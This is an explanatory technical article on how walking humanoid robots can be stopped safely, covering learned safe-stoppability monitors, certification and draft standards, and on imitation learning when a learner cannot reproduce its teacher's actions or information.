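For most industrial machines, the last fallback is an emergency stop that cuts the power. On a fixed robot arm, brakes then hold the joints still without electricity or software. A walking humanoid falls over when its power is cut, because its motors must constantly correct its balance. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that a collapsing one could trap a toddler or a pet. A stop command can therefore be infeasible for a humanoid.

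### Stopping under power

Machinery standards define several types of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the actuators powered until the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.

Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the humanoid robot Digit, explains in *Built for the Real World* that an earlier version depended on a safety controller outside the robot and would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which it unveiled in March 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025).

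A category 1 stop still ends with a power cut, so the robot needs a final posture that, unlike standing, holds without power. The newest model, Digit 5, can sit down when people come near (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*). Sitting probably makes a power cut less dangerous, though that depends on how stable the seated robot is.

Until it reaches its final posture, a humanoid needs a fallback controller, a program that takes over when the stop order arrives and brings the robot to a stable position. Freezing the joints is often not enough. In a textbook model of walking, a body moving at speed v, with its centre of mass at height h, can come to rest only if its foot supports it at a point

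v√(h/g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Roboticists call this the capture point. At 0.8 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.7 m up, it is 21 cm ahead. If the robot is standing on one foot whose toes are only 10 cm ahead, it tips over them unless it finishes the step.

Braking harder is not always safer, because an abrupt halt can disturb a robot more than its balance controller can handle (Ding, Cui and colleagues, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

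### Safe-stoppability

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask from which states a humanoid would survive a stop. They define the safe-stoppability of a state x as

V(x) = Pr(x_T is in the end set for some T ≤ T_max, and x_t is safe for every t from 0 to T),

where the robot starts at x and the fallback controller chooses every action. The end set contains the stable final postures, T_max is the time allowed, and "safe" rules out falls, forbidden collisions and joints beyond their limits. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least some threshold α, such as 0.95.

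The value V depends on the fallback as well as the state. Suppose the cart is 3 m from a wall and moving at 2 m/s. A fallback that brakes at 1 m/s² stops it in 2 m, so V is 1. A gentler fallback that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 4 m, so V is 0. Now suppose the floor has a one in ten chance of being slippery, which would limit the harder fallback to 0.6 m/s². The cart would need 3.3 m to stop on a slippery floor and would hit the wall, so V for the harder fallback is 0.9.

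A robot can be inside the viability kernel, meaning that some sequence of actions would keep it from failing, and still crash when someone presses the stop button, because the installed fallback doesn't use those actions.

### How PRISM learns where a stop will work

Calculating V exactly is impractical for a humanoid, so Sun and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it from the robot's current state. They call the network a monitor and the training method PRISM. Their test robot, a Unitree G1, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. The fallback brought the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default posture. It did not account for nearby objects, so an arm could hit something while moving into position.

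The method has four steps:

1. The robot performs the task while a computer records its states.
2. A simulator starts from a recorded state, runs the fallback to the end and labels the state safe or unsafe.
3. The monitor trains on these labels.
4. The robot performs the task again. The simulator tests states closely spaced in time where the monitor tends to make large errors, and fewer states elsewhere. The monitor retrains, and the cycle repeats.

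The simulator is essential because nobody can put a real robot back into the middle of a stride, and a failed stop could wreck the robot. The fourth step saves effort because each label requires a complete simulated stop, and most states are easy to classify. The difficult ones tend to lie near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states.

Each label is a single yes or no, but a network trained on many of them with an ordinary loss function learns the probability of a safe stop. Sun and colleagues distort this probability by weighting unsafe examples differently from safe ones, because unsafe ones are rarer. If V is the true probability of a safe stop and unsafe examples count w times as much as safe ones, the ideal output is V/(V + w(1 − V)). With w = 3, a state with a 90% chance of a safe stop gets a score of 0.75. A designer therefore can't read the score as the chance of a safe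 stop and has to set the threshold by testing.

The table compares PRISM with sampling states evenly along each run.

| States from | Sampling | Runs | Labelled states | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
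| Real G1 | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real G1 | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real G1 | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With the same number of runs, PRISM needed about 40% fewer labels and did about as well on unsafe states. Its advantage at an equal number of labels is harder to interpret, because its labels came from more runs. After 30 simulated runs and 4,332 labels, PRISM recognised 73.5% of unsafe states, a smaller share than the even-sampling method recognised after 30 runs. The greater variety of runs probably explains part of PRISM's later gain.

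The results for the real G1 come from five runs that the monitor had not trained on. The states were real, but the stops were simulated, so the test can't show how often the physical robot would have fallen or hit something.

About 35% of the evenly sampled states from the real robot were unsafe, so the simulator would predict a fall or collision about a third of the time if a stop order arrived at a random moment in this task. Walking was mostly safe, and most of the danger came when the robot picked up or put down the object. In a typical simulated failure, the legs stayed still while the upper body hit something.

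The monitor also detected a smaller share of unsafe states, 74.7% instead of 88.8%, when Sun and colleagues raised the simulated floor friction. They explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little during a sudden halt, but on a grippier floor the robot tips over the edge of its foot instead. Changes to joint damping and motor response made almost no difference.

### Stopping early enough

A monitor can also trigger the stop itself before the robot gets into trouble. How often it does so depends on the threshold. Sun and colleagues tested several thresholds in simulation, with a score that rises with danger, so a lower threshold means more caution:

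| Threshold | Safe states flagged | Unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 38.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.51 | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.53 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.57 | 1.1% | 18.5% |

False alarms could make the robot useless. On the real robot's states, PRISM flagged 30% of the safe states and 94.1% of the unsafe ones. If 35% of states are unsafe, PRISM would flag about half of all states. A robot that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish picking anything up. Sun and colleagues leave connecting the monitor to the controller for future work, so they have not measured how false alarms would affect the robot's performance.

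An alarm can also come too late. Once a state is unsafe, triggering the fallback is likely to cause the accident that the monitor predicts, so the alarm has to come while a stop still works. For example, the cart at 2 m/s must start braking 2 m from the wall. If its monitor checks every half second, the cart travels 1 m between checks, so the monitor has to trigger the stop whenever the cart is less than 3 m from the wall.

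If someone orders a stop when the robot is already in an unsafe state, it may be better to delay the stop. A robot with its hand inside a machine, for example, might do less damage by withdrawing the hand first. Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery controller that steers the robot back to a state where it can stop safely before the fallback begins. But the robot then keeps moving after a person has pressed the button, which could seriously injure that person if their arm is in the way.

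It is better to ensure in advance that the robot can obey a stop order. A planner could allow an action only if the next state is stoppable, much as a predictive safety filter always keeps a backup plan. With the fallback in this experiment, such a rule would forbid about a third of the task, including much of the picking and placing, so the designer would have to change the fallback too, perhaps by having it retrace the hand's path before moving the arms to their default posture. Sun and colleagues propose using the failures the simulator finds to improve the fallback in this way. Walking more slowly also helps, because the distance to the capture point is proportional to speed.

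### The difficulty of certifying a stop

Ding and colleagues examined how far existing safety standards can cover a humanoid's emergency stop. They built a 3 m by 1.5 m work cell in which a G1 humanoid picked up and dropped a one-inch cube. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guarded the open side. If someone crossed it or pressed the stop button, a safety controller wirelessly ordered the robot to stand still with its motors on. The team tentatively compares this to a category 1 stop, but the classification depends on whether and when the power goes off.

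Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the light curtain, the button and the safety controller. In a conventional Siemens system that Ding and colleagues used for comparison, engineers can also calculate one for the last link, a pair of switches that cut the power and have about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, the last link is the wireless connection and the robot's balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established a failure rate for this link. The team calls this the fail-passive gap, because the standards assume that a machine without power is safe.

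The team interrupted communication in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still stay upright through 12 stops in a row 28% of the time. The team left reliability tests and full measurements of stopping distance to a later study.

The robot's stopping time also determines how far away people must stay. The standard formula is

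S = K·T + C,

where K is a walking person's speed (1.6 m/s), T is the total time to stop, and C allows for how far someone can reach through the beams undetected. In the worst case T was about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's own halt took 1 second. Even with C at zero, the curtain has to be 1.76 m from the danger, more than the cell's shorter side. A robot walking towards the curtain needs still more room.

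Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor that recognises over 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, one of the levels that engineers use to rate safety functions. Ding, Cui and Wang, who worked on both papers, are more cautious in the later one, which states that a learned monitor does not by itself supply the evidence needed for certification. Their caution seems right, because the percentage of states classified correctly is a poor substitute for a failure rate. If a robot entered one unsafe state an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of them would miss one about every 160 hours, though most misses would be harmless because nobody would order a stop at that moment. The conventional Siemens system, by contrast, has roughly one dangerous failure in 80 million hours.

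### Standards still in draft

As of August 2026, no published safety standard covered industrial robots that must keep their balance, according to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026). In June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed a standard for them, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. The draft covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls, so some teleoperated humanoids would fall outside it. It also excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial settings.

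Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). That suggests publication in mid-2028, after the European Union's new Machinery Regulation takes effect in early 2027. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reported that international standards for humanoids were still in development and cited a projection that more than 50,000 humanoids would ship that year.

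China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) interview *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) mentions a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed, the capture point in the earlier example would be 13 cm ahead instead of 21 cm. Most of the other requirements in the interview concern capability, such as successfully grasping rigid objects at least 90% of the time.

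Manufacturers have relied on physically separating robots from people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind barriers, but that the company designed Digit 5 to work near people without them. It also reports that humanoids with legs are still less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger risk to people nearby.

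## What goes wrong when a learner copies actions it cannot reproduce

A robot may store an order it could not carry out and train on it later. Most guarantees for imitation learning don't cover this case, because they assume the learner could in principle adopt the teacher's policy. A learner's policy class is the set of policies it could adopt, given its body, sensors and network. If the teacher's policy is outside this class, the learning problem is misspecified.

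The guarantee for DAgger, in which the teacher labels the states that the learner visits, shows what changes. Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds and data, the learner's total cost over T steps is at most

(the teacher's cost) + u·T·ε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best policy in the class at the visited states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. ε_N can be zero if the class contains the teacher's policy. Otherwise, some error remains no matter how many labels the teacher supplies.

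Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that misspecification also affects how errors grow over a long task in behavioural cloning. If the learner's policy class contains the teacher's policy, a learner that copies recordings with the standard logarithmic loss approaches the teacher at a rate that doesn't depend on the task's length. If it doesn't, the learner's error can be about H times that of the best policy in the class, where H is the number of steps. The same weakness affects any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including interactive ones. A statistical method can avoid it, but needs too much computation to be practical.

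### A gap and a bridge

Suppose a teacher crosses a 1 m gap by running at 3 m/s and hopping. The hop lasts half a second, so the teacher travels 1.5 m and lands safely. The learner can hop just as high but can't run faster than 1 m/s, so it travels 0.5 m and falls in. A bridge crosses the gap 5 m to one side, but the teacher never uses it because jumping is quicker.

A common imitation loss is the squared difference between the teacher's velocity and the learner's. On the approach to the gap, it gives:

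| Learner's action | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run at the gap at 1 m/s | (3 − 1)² = 4 | Falls in |
| Stand still | 3² = 9 | Stays on the near side |
| Walk sideways to the bridge at 1 m/s | 3² + 1² = 10 | Crosses |

The action nearest to the teacher's has the lowest loss but the worst result, and the best available action has the highest loss. More demonstrations of the jump don't change this ranking. DAgger doesn't help either, because the teacher still labels the correct action as running at the gap and jumping, even when the learner is halfway to the bridge. If every mismatch counts as an error, ε_N is 1, and DAgger's guarantee is too weak to rule out a fall.

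The loss also doesn't reflect where a shortfall matters. The learner is 2 m/s too slow throughout, which only makes it late on open ground but is fatal at the edge of the gap. To find out which mistakes are serious, it has to try actions, preferably in simulation.

Giving the jump less weight in training, or letting the learner stop, could keep it out of the gap, but neither would teach it to use the bridge. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a learner that can stop instead of continuing to imitate. Its guarantee weakens gradually under misspecification, depending on the probability that even the best available policy departs from the teacher's at some point in the task. At the gap, this probability is 1 because the learner is too slow from the start.

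### Practising from states the learner can reach

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, attribute a learner's shortfall to three sources of error:

- optimisation error, from an imperfect search among the available policies
- finite-sample error, from having too few demonstrations
- misspecification error, from a policy class that doesn't contain the teacher's policy

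More computing can reduce optimisation error and more demonstrations can reduce finite-sample error, but neither reduces misspecification error.

Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations instead of copying each action. One network learns a reward that is high for the teacher's behaviour and low for the learner's. The policy then trains by trial and error to earn this reward, and the two steps alternate. With unlimited demonstrations, the learned policies fall short of the teacher by at most

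H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R|/n)

on average, where ε is the error of the policy search, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. A more accurate search shrinks the second term, and more rounds shrink the third.

The first term, ε_Π, is the misspecification error. At the states the teacher visits, it compares the best improvement that any action could make to the learner's current policy with the best improvement available within the policy class. It is the worst case over all policies and rewards. The learner can therefore act differently from the teacher and still have a small ε_Π if it has another way to do nearly as well.

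This term grows in proportion to H rather than H², so errors don't compound. But the reward per step is at most 1, so the learner can never fall short by more than H, which makes the bound informative only when ε_Π is below 1. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that without some condition of this kind, no method can guarantee good results with a reasonable amount of practice, even if it can consult the teacher at every step.

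To reduce the practice needed, earlier methods started a simulated learner in states taken from the teacher's demonstrations. Some of this practice is useless when the learner cannot reproduce the teacher's actions. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there. A robot without a sense of touch might bring a peg close to a hole but be unable to insert it as a person would. At the gap, a learner that started on the bridge would practise something it can use, while one that started in mid-air at 3 m/s would practise a landing it will never make.

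The best starting states are therefore those that the learner's best available policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest adding recordings from machines with the same limits as the learner, even if those machines perform worse than the teacher. In their analysis, the benefit depends on how well these recordings cover the states that matter, so recordings that never include the bridge would not help.

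In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to solve a maze. The teacher used one corridor, but a block in the learner's maze forced the learner to take another. They ran the same algorithm with three sets of starting states: the maze's normal start, the teacher's states, and states from a policy trained in the blocked maze. The learner solved the maze only with the last set. In another test, a 50-step limit put the second half of the maze out of reach, and the learner improved faster when it started from states it could reach than when it started from the teacher's states.

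The team also changed the learners' joint ranges and made some body parts up to 50% larger. They could not place these learners in the teacher's states without deforming the learners' bodies. Learning was faster when they started the learners from states recorded with the new body than when they always started them from the beginning. Behavioural cloning did poorly throughout.

These tests gave the learner a lot of help. The reachable states came from a policy that had already mastered the task under the learner's limits, so the results show the value of good starting states but not how to find them. In the blocked maze, the designers in effect decided which part of the teacher's behaviour mattered by making the inferred reward depend only on the ant's position along one axis. If the reward had depended on the ant's full position, the learner might have lost reward for taking a corridor the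 teacher never used.

The benefit also disappeared in a test with a humanoid, where the team used noisy recordings and could not place the robot directly in a chosen state. The theory does not account for tasks in which one mistake is final, such as falling into the gap.

### Teachers who know more than the learner

A teacher can also have better information than the learner. Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the learner acquires by imitation. They illustrate it with a "lighthouse" example, a corridor of cells numbered from −N to N. The learner starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end, but the learner can see only i cells in each direction. Suppose the teacher labels states that the learner reached by wandering at random, so the learner cannot infer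 from its path where the goal is.

Weihs and colleagues prove that if the learner's only limit is what it can see, imitation leads to an average of the teacher's actions over all the states that look the same:

π(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | the learner sees o in state s].

In the middle of the corridor, half the labels are "left" and half are "right", so the learner goes each way with equal probability at every step. It wanders until it sees an end, then heads for the goal.

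The learner would do much better to keep walking in one direction until it saw an end, then turn back if the goal was not there. With N = 10 and i = 1, the teacher needs 10 steps. The search takes 9 steps to see an end, then 1 or 19 more to reach the goal, for an average total of 19. Random wandering takes 9² = 81 steps on average just to see an end, for an average total of 91.

The imitation loss is nevertheless lower for a learner that wanders. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the learner assigns to the teacher's action. In the middle of the corridor, a learner that assigns 50% to each direction has a loss of 0.69. One that goes right with 99% probability has an average loss of 2.3, because the teacher goes left half the time and the learner assigns only 1% to that action.

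A simple count of matching actions doesn't identify the better policy either. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) gives the highest rate at which any learner can agree with a better-informed teacher:

E[max over actions a of P(teacher chooses a | what the learner sees)].

In the middle of the corridor, this ceiling is 50%. Wandering and walking steadily right both reach it, although wandering takes nearly five times as long.

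Weihs and colleagues trained learners on a two-dimensional version of the task. When the teacher and learner could see equally far, the learner did nearly as well as its view allowed. It did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further than the learner, although the largest differences did not always produce the worst results.

### Switching between imitation and reward

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher where the learner has enough information to do so and relies on the task's reward elsewhere. It minimises

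w·(imitation loss) + (1 − w)·(reward loss), with w = e^(−αd).

Here α is a constant, and d measures how far the teacher's action probabilities are from those of an auxiliary policy that only imitates. Once an end of the corridor is in view, the auxiliary policy can match the teacher, so d is 0 and w is 1. In the middle, the teacher always chooses one action while the auxiliary policy is split evenly between two, so d is ln 2. With α = 4, w is then 1/16, and the learner trains almost entirely on reward.

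In the task with four doors, where learning the code earns 1 point, ADVISOR earned the full point. Pure imitation averaged −0.59, reinforcement learning alone 0, and other combinations of the two −0.17. The team designed this task to expose the imitation gap, and results were closer on more ordinary tasks. In navigating to a given point in simulated homes, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. In finding an object, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time and imitation 13.6%, but reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 31.6%. After a tenth of the training, however, ADVISOR was finding the object twice as often as reinforcement learning.

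In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) used simulated locomotion to compare copying a better-informed teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning. They found that the better choice depends on how random the hidden dynamics are, and that a teacher trained with extra motor noise can be better to copy.

ADVISOR needs a reward signal, which may not exist when a person is teaching by demonstration. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows et al., 2024) addresses this case. In its main example, one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening at the doors uses up 1 point and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows where it is, so it never listens. A learner that copies the teacher opens a door at random and loses 45 points on average, while one that listens first earns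 9 (ignoring any discount for delay).

Their method infers what the teacher values from the demonstrations, adds the designer's estimate of the penalty for exploring, and uses a simulator to train a policy that weighs the two. The estimate can be rough in this example, because listening beats a random choice whenever the penalty for listening is below 55 points. Its accuracy would matter more if a wrong guess lost fewer points.

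### Training a teacher that the learner can imitate

When the teacher is a trained policy, designers can change the teacher instead. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train teacher and student together and reduce the teacher's reward wherever the student's actions differ from the teacher's. They also adjust the teacher's network directly to bring its actions closer to the student's. Producing a camera image for the student at every step would be slow, so an extra network predicts the student's actions from the teacher's data.

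In one of their tests, which resembles the gap and the bridge, a short path leads through a maze of lava, but the student cannot tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the path, and its students fail. A teacher trained with the penalty learns to walk around the maze, and its student reaches the goal in every test run.

In another test, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where they were, while the student had only a forward-facing camera. With the penalty, the teacher learned to face the way it was flying, which kept the pillars in view. The student succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 38% for the same system without the penalty or the direct adjustment, 8% for DAgger and 5% for behavioural cloning. The teachers all succeeded more than 98% of the time, so most of the gap between student and teacher remained.

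The method worked better for a robot arm opening a drawer, where the teacher learned not to block the camera's view of the handle. Depending on the size of the penalty, the student succeeded in 77% to 95% of attempts, compared with 61% without alignment. Every teacher still opened the drawer every time.

### Restricting what the teacher can know

Mammadov and colleagues' method, RAIL, limits the information the teacher can act on. The teacher and student each have an encoder that converts their observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two encoders' lists similar when they come from the same moment and different when they come from different moments. This favours information that both can observe and tends to remove what only the teacher can see. The teacher learns the task from these lists alone, and the student then uses the same policy with its own encoder.

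The encoders must not train on the task's reward, because when they did, the teacher's private information leaked into the lists. In a task called Corners, where only the teacher could see which corner was the target, the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28% while the teacher's stayed at 100%.

The team compared several methods in simulation. In TunnelVision, the student had to avoid obstacles while seeing only the three cells in front of it. CollectHealth was a three-dimensional navigation task, and QuarterCheetah was a running task with parts of the student's images hidden. Each table cell gives the teacher's score, then the student's. Scores are success rates for the first three tasks and total reward for the last.

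| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 100%, 38% | 100%, 15% | 100%, 84% | 2,187, −484 |
| Messikommer and colleagues' method | 93%, 37% | 95%, 74% | 93%, 49% | 963, 721 |
| RAIL | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 98% | 2,628, 2,510 |
| Student alone, by reinforcement learning | –, 100% | –, 100% | –, 78% | –, 1,824 |

In these tests, Messikommer and colleagues' method lowered the teacher's success rate by 5 to 7 percentage points and its reward in QuarterCheetah by more than half. RAIL hardly lowered the teacher's performance, and in QuarterCheetah its teacher did better than the unrestricted one. But in Corners and TunnelVision, a student that learned from reward without any teacher did as well as RAIL's student.

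The success rates also don't show how many extra moves searching takes in Corners. The grid is 9 by 9 and the robot starts in the centre, so a teacher that knows the target can reach it in 4 diagonal moves. A teacher that doesn't know has to try the corners in turn, which takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, or 16 on average. Both count as successes because the limit is 60 moves. Mammadov and colleagues checked whether RAIL's teacher lacked the information by training another network to identify the target from the teacher's encoded observations. The network was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The teacher therefore had to search, and its student could copy the search.

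RAIL handles differences in what the teacher and learner can sense, but assumes that both can take the same actions, so it would not help a slow learner copy a fast teacher. In that case, the designer could train the teacher under the learner's speed limit.

### Making demonstrations and corrections consistent

A human or scripted teacher cannot train on a penalty, but designers can still change what the teacher demonstrates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, for a precise manipulation competition held in simulation. Their scripted teacher almost always succeeded, but its student often failed. The student had no memory and acted on the robot's joint positions and images from a camera on the robot's hand.

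They concluded that a student can imitate a teacher only if the teacher acts the same way in states that look the same to the student and has a margin for error larger than the student's errors.

Harmless-looking pauses broke the first condition. The teacher sometimes held still for 10 to 15 steps after putting a peg in its slot. The student learned to hold still when it saw an image of the peg in the slot, and since holding still didn't change the image, it never let go of the peg. One version failed in all 240 attempts, typically for this reason.

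A different failure arose because the teacher always started to push a switch from 4 cm above it. The student learned to move down 4 cm rather than to push until it reached the switch, so if it started 10 mm too high, it stopped about 11 mm short. Varying the starting height and shortening the pauses raised successes from 439 to 497 in 500 attempts, although the team also doubled the amount of data.

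Corrections caused trouble when they conflicted with the demonstrations. In a task with letter-shaped pegs, the teacher took over when the student made a mistake, as in HG-DAgger. The teacher first raised the hand to 2 cm above the grasping position, but in the ordinary demonstrations the hand went straight down. The student learned to hover at 1.5 to 2 cm, where the two movements cancelled out, and hovering accounted for 48 of 83 failures in one test. The team then had the teacher continue from the hand's current height and added another round of corrections. Failures to grasp the peg at all fell from 88 to 11 in 480 attempts.

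This and other changes to the data raised the official score on the task from 0.44 to 0.82, with 32% more episodes and the same network. A human supervisor who always backs the arm away before helping could cause the same hovering, even though the robot can carry out each correction.

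## Estimating feasibility and warning the teacher

Designers can rewrite a scripted teacher, but they have little control over human demonstrations and corrections, some of which will be infeasible. A feasibility score estimates how closely a machine could reproduce a demonstrated motion. A learner can use the score to give infeasible motions less weight in training, and an interface can show the score to teachers so that they change the motion.

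### Three ways to test a motion

An analytical test compares the motion with a geometric model of the robot. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleCap*, mounted a phone on a handheld gripper with which people demonstrate tasks when no robot is present. The phone tracks the gripper and checks three conditions 60 times a second:

- some set of joint angles would put the robot's hand in the same pose
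- no joint i has to turn faster than its limit, so maxᵢ |q̇ᵢ|/q̇ᵢ,max ≤ 1, where q̇ᵢ is the joint's speed
- parts of the arm that aren't neighbours stay at least 2 cm apart

A joint that can turn at 180° per second, for example, can turn 3° between two checks. If the motion requires 4°, the ratio is 1.33 and the motion fails. The calculation takes about 0.3 ms and needs no data from the robot. But it leaves out the weight of the load, the strength of the motors and any object the arm might hit.

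Learned models can include some of these effects. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, trained two neural networks on recordings of a robot's own movements. The inverse model estimates which action would take the robot's hand from one demonstrated pose to the next. The forward model then predicts where that action would really put the hand. A pose has six components, three for position and three for orientation, and each gets a score

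f_d = exp(−|p̃_d − p_d|/σ),

where p_d is the demonstrated value, p̃_d is the predicted one and σ sets how quickly the score falls. The overall score is the average of the six.

Suppose the robot's hand can move at most 2 cm per step and σ is 3 cm. If the teacher's hand moves 3 cm, the inverse model outputs full speed and the forward model predicts 2 cm. The 1 cm shortfall gives a score of 0.72. If the teacher's hand moves 7 cm, the shortfall is 5 cm and the score is 0.19. Averaging the component scores can hide a motion the robot can't perform. If one of six components scores 0 and the rest score 1, the overall score is still 0.83.

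The remaining test asks whether the motion resembles anything the robot has already done. It comes from *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, whose method is called EF-GAIfO. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, trains on pairs of successive states from the robot's own experience. It reconstructs familiar pairs well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each state variable, the method takes the larger squared error of the two states, and it averages these into a single error e. The weight is

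w = (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low),

cut off at 0 and 1, where τ_low and τ_high are thresholds. This requires no model of the robot's body, but it measures familiarity, which is only a stand-in for feasibility.

The tests can give different results. Suppose someone demonstrates braking at 0.9 m/s² for a cart on a wet floor, where its brakes can deliver only 0.8 m/s². An analytical test that uses the dry-floor figure of 1 m/s² accepts the demonstration. Learned models trained on the wet floor would predict that the cart will brake less sharply than demonstrated. On a dry floor, the cart could copy the demonstration, but if it has only braked gently before, the similarity test gives the demonstration a low score.

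### Why a graded score keeps more data

Feasibility weighting began with Cao and Sadigh's *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021). Their method puts a simulated learner in the first state of a demonstration. At each step, an inverse model picks the action that should take the learner from wherever it is to the demonstration's next state, and the simulator executes it. If F is the average distance between the demonstrated states and the learner's, the score is

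w = 1 − (F − d_min)/(d_max − d_min),

cut off at 0 and 1. The lower threshold, d_min, is the smallest F that the method finds for motions known to be feasible, so that the inverse model's ordinary errors don't count against a demonstration. The upper threshold, d_max, comes from feasible motions with small disturbances added.

Cao and Sadigh chose a graded score because a yes-or-no test can't distinguish a nearly feasible motion from one that is far from feasible. Suppose two teachers stop their own carts from 2 m/s, one at 1.25 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s². They stop after 1.6 m and 0.5 m, while the learner's cart needs 2 m. A yes-or-no test rejects both demonstrations. For simplicity, let F be the difference in stopping position, with d_min at 0.1 m and d_max at 1 m. The first demonstration then scores 0.67 and the second 0. The first is worth keeping, because a learner that copies it will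 brake at about the right place and stop 40 cm past the teacher's stopping point.

The score ignores the surroundings, which determine whether 40 cm matters. If there is a wall 1.8 m ahead, the learner that copies the first demonstration hits it at 0.6 m/s. A high score therefore means that the learner can stay close to the teacher's motion, but not necessarily close enough to be safe.

An infeasible motion can also be partly useful. *X-Diffusion* (2025) trains a policy to remove random noise from recorded actions. Heavy noise hides details such as the angle of a grasp but leaves the general direction of the movement. The method uses a human action only at noise levels where a classifier can't distinguish it from a robot's. In tasks with plates and pans, people often grasped from the side, which the robot couldn't do. Adding all the human data helped little or made the policy worse, while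 the selective method beat training on robot data alone.

### What feasibility weighting achieved on its own

Cao and Sadigh also gave each demonstration an optimality score for how well it performed the task, and multiplied the two scores. The table shows the total reward learners earned in some of the tests (higher is better). In each test, 1% of the demonstrations were skilled ones by the learner's own kind of body. Half of the rest were clumsy demonstrations by that same kind of body, and the other half were skilled ones by a different kind.

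| Learner | No scores | Feasibility only | Optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, back joint fixed | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer, front joint fixed | 12 | 0.3 | 150 | 167 |
| Ant, legs along x-axis | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Ant, legs along y-axis | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
| Real robot arm | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

Feasibility alone made a large difference for only one of the ants. This is unsurprising, because a clumsy demonstration by the right body is still feasible. Adding feasibility to optimality helped in every case. But the optimality score requires the total reward of each demonstration, which people correcting a robot rarely supply.

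The inverse model is another weak point. It trains on random movements, which seldom include anything like a skilled stride. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, therefore replaced it with a policy that practises following the demonstrations under the learner's own dynamics. The score depends on how far this policy strays:

w = exp((−Σ γᵗ·D_t − C)/σ).

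Here D_t is the distance from the demonstration at step t, γ is 0.9, and C is a constant usually chosen so that the best demonstration scores 1. With that choice of C, the most feasible demonstration scores 1 even if the learner can't reproduce any of them, so the score can't show whether a single correction is feasible. The factor γᵗ also shrinks an error at step 50 to about 0.5% of its size, so a motion that becomes impossible late can still score highly.

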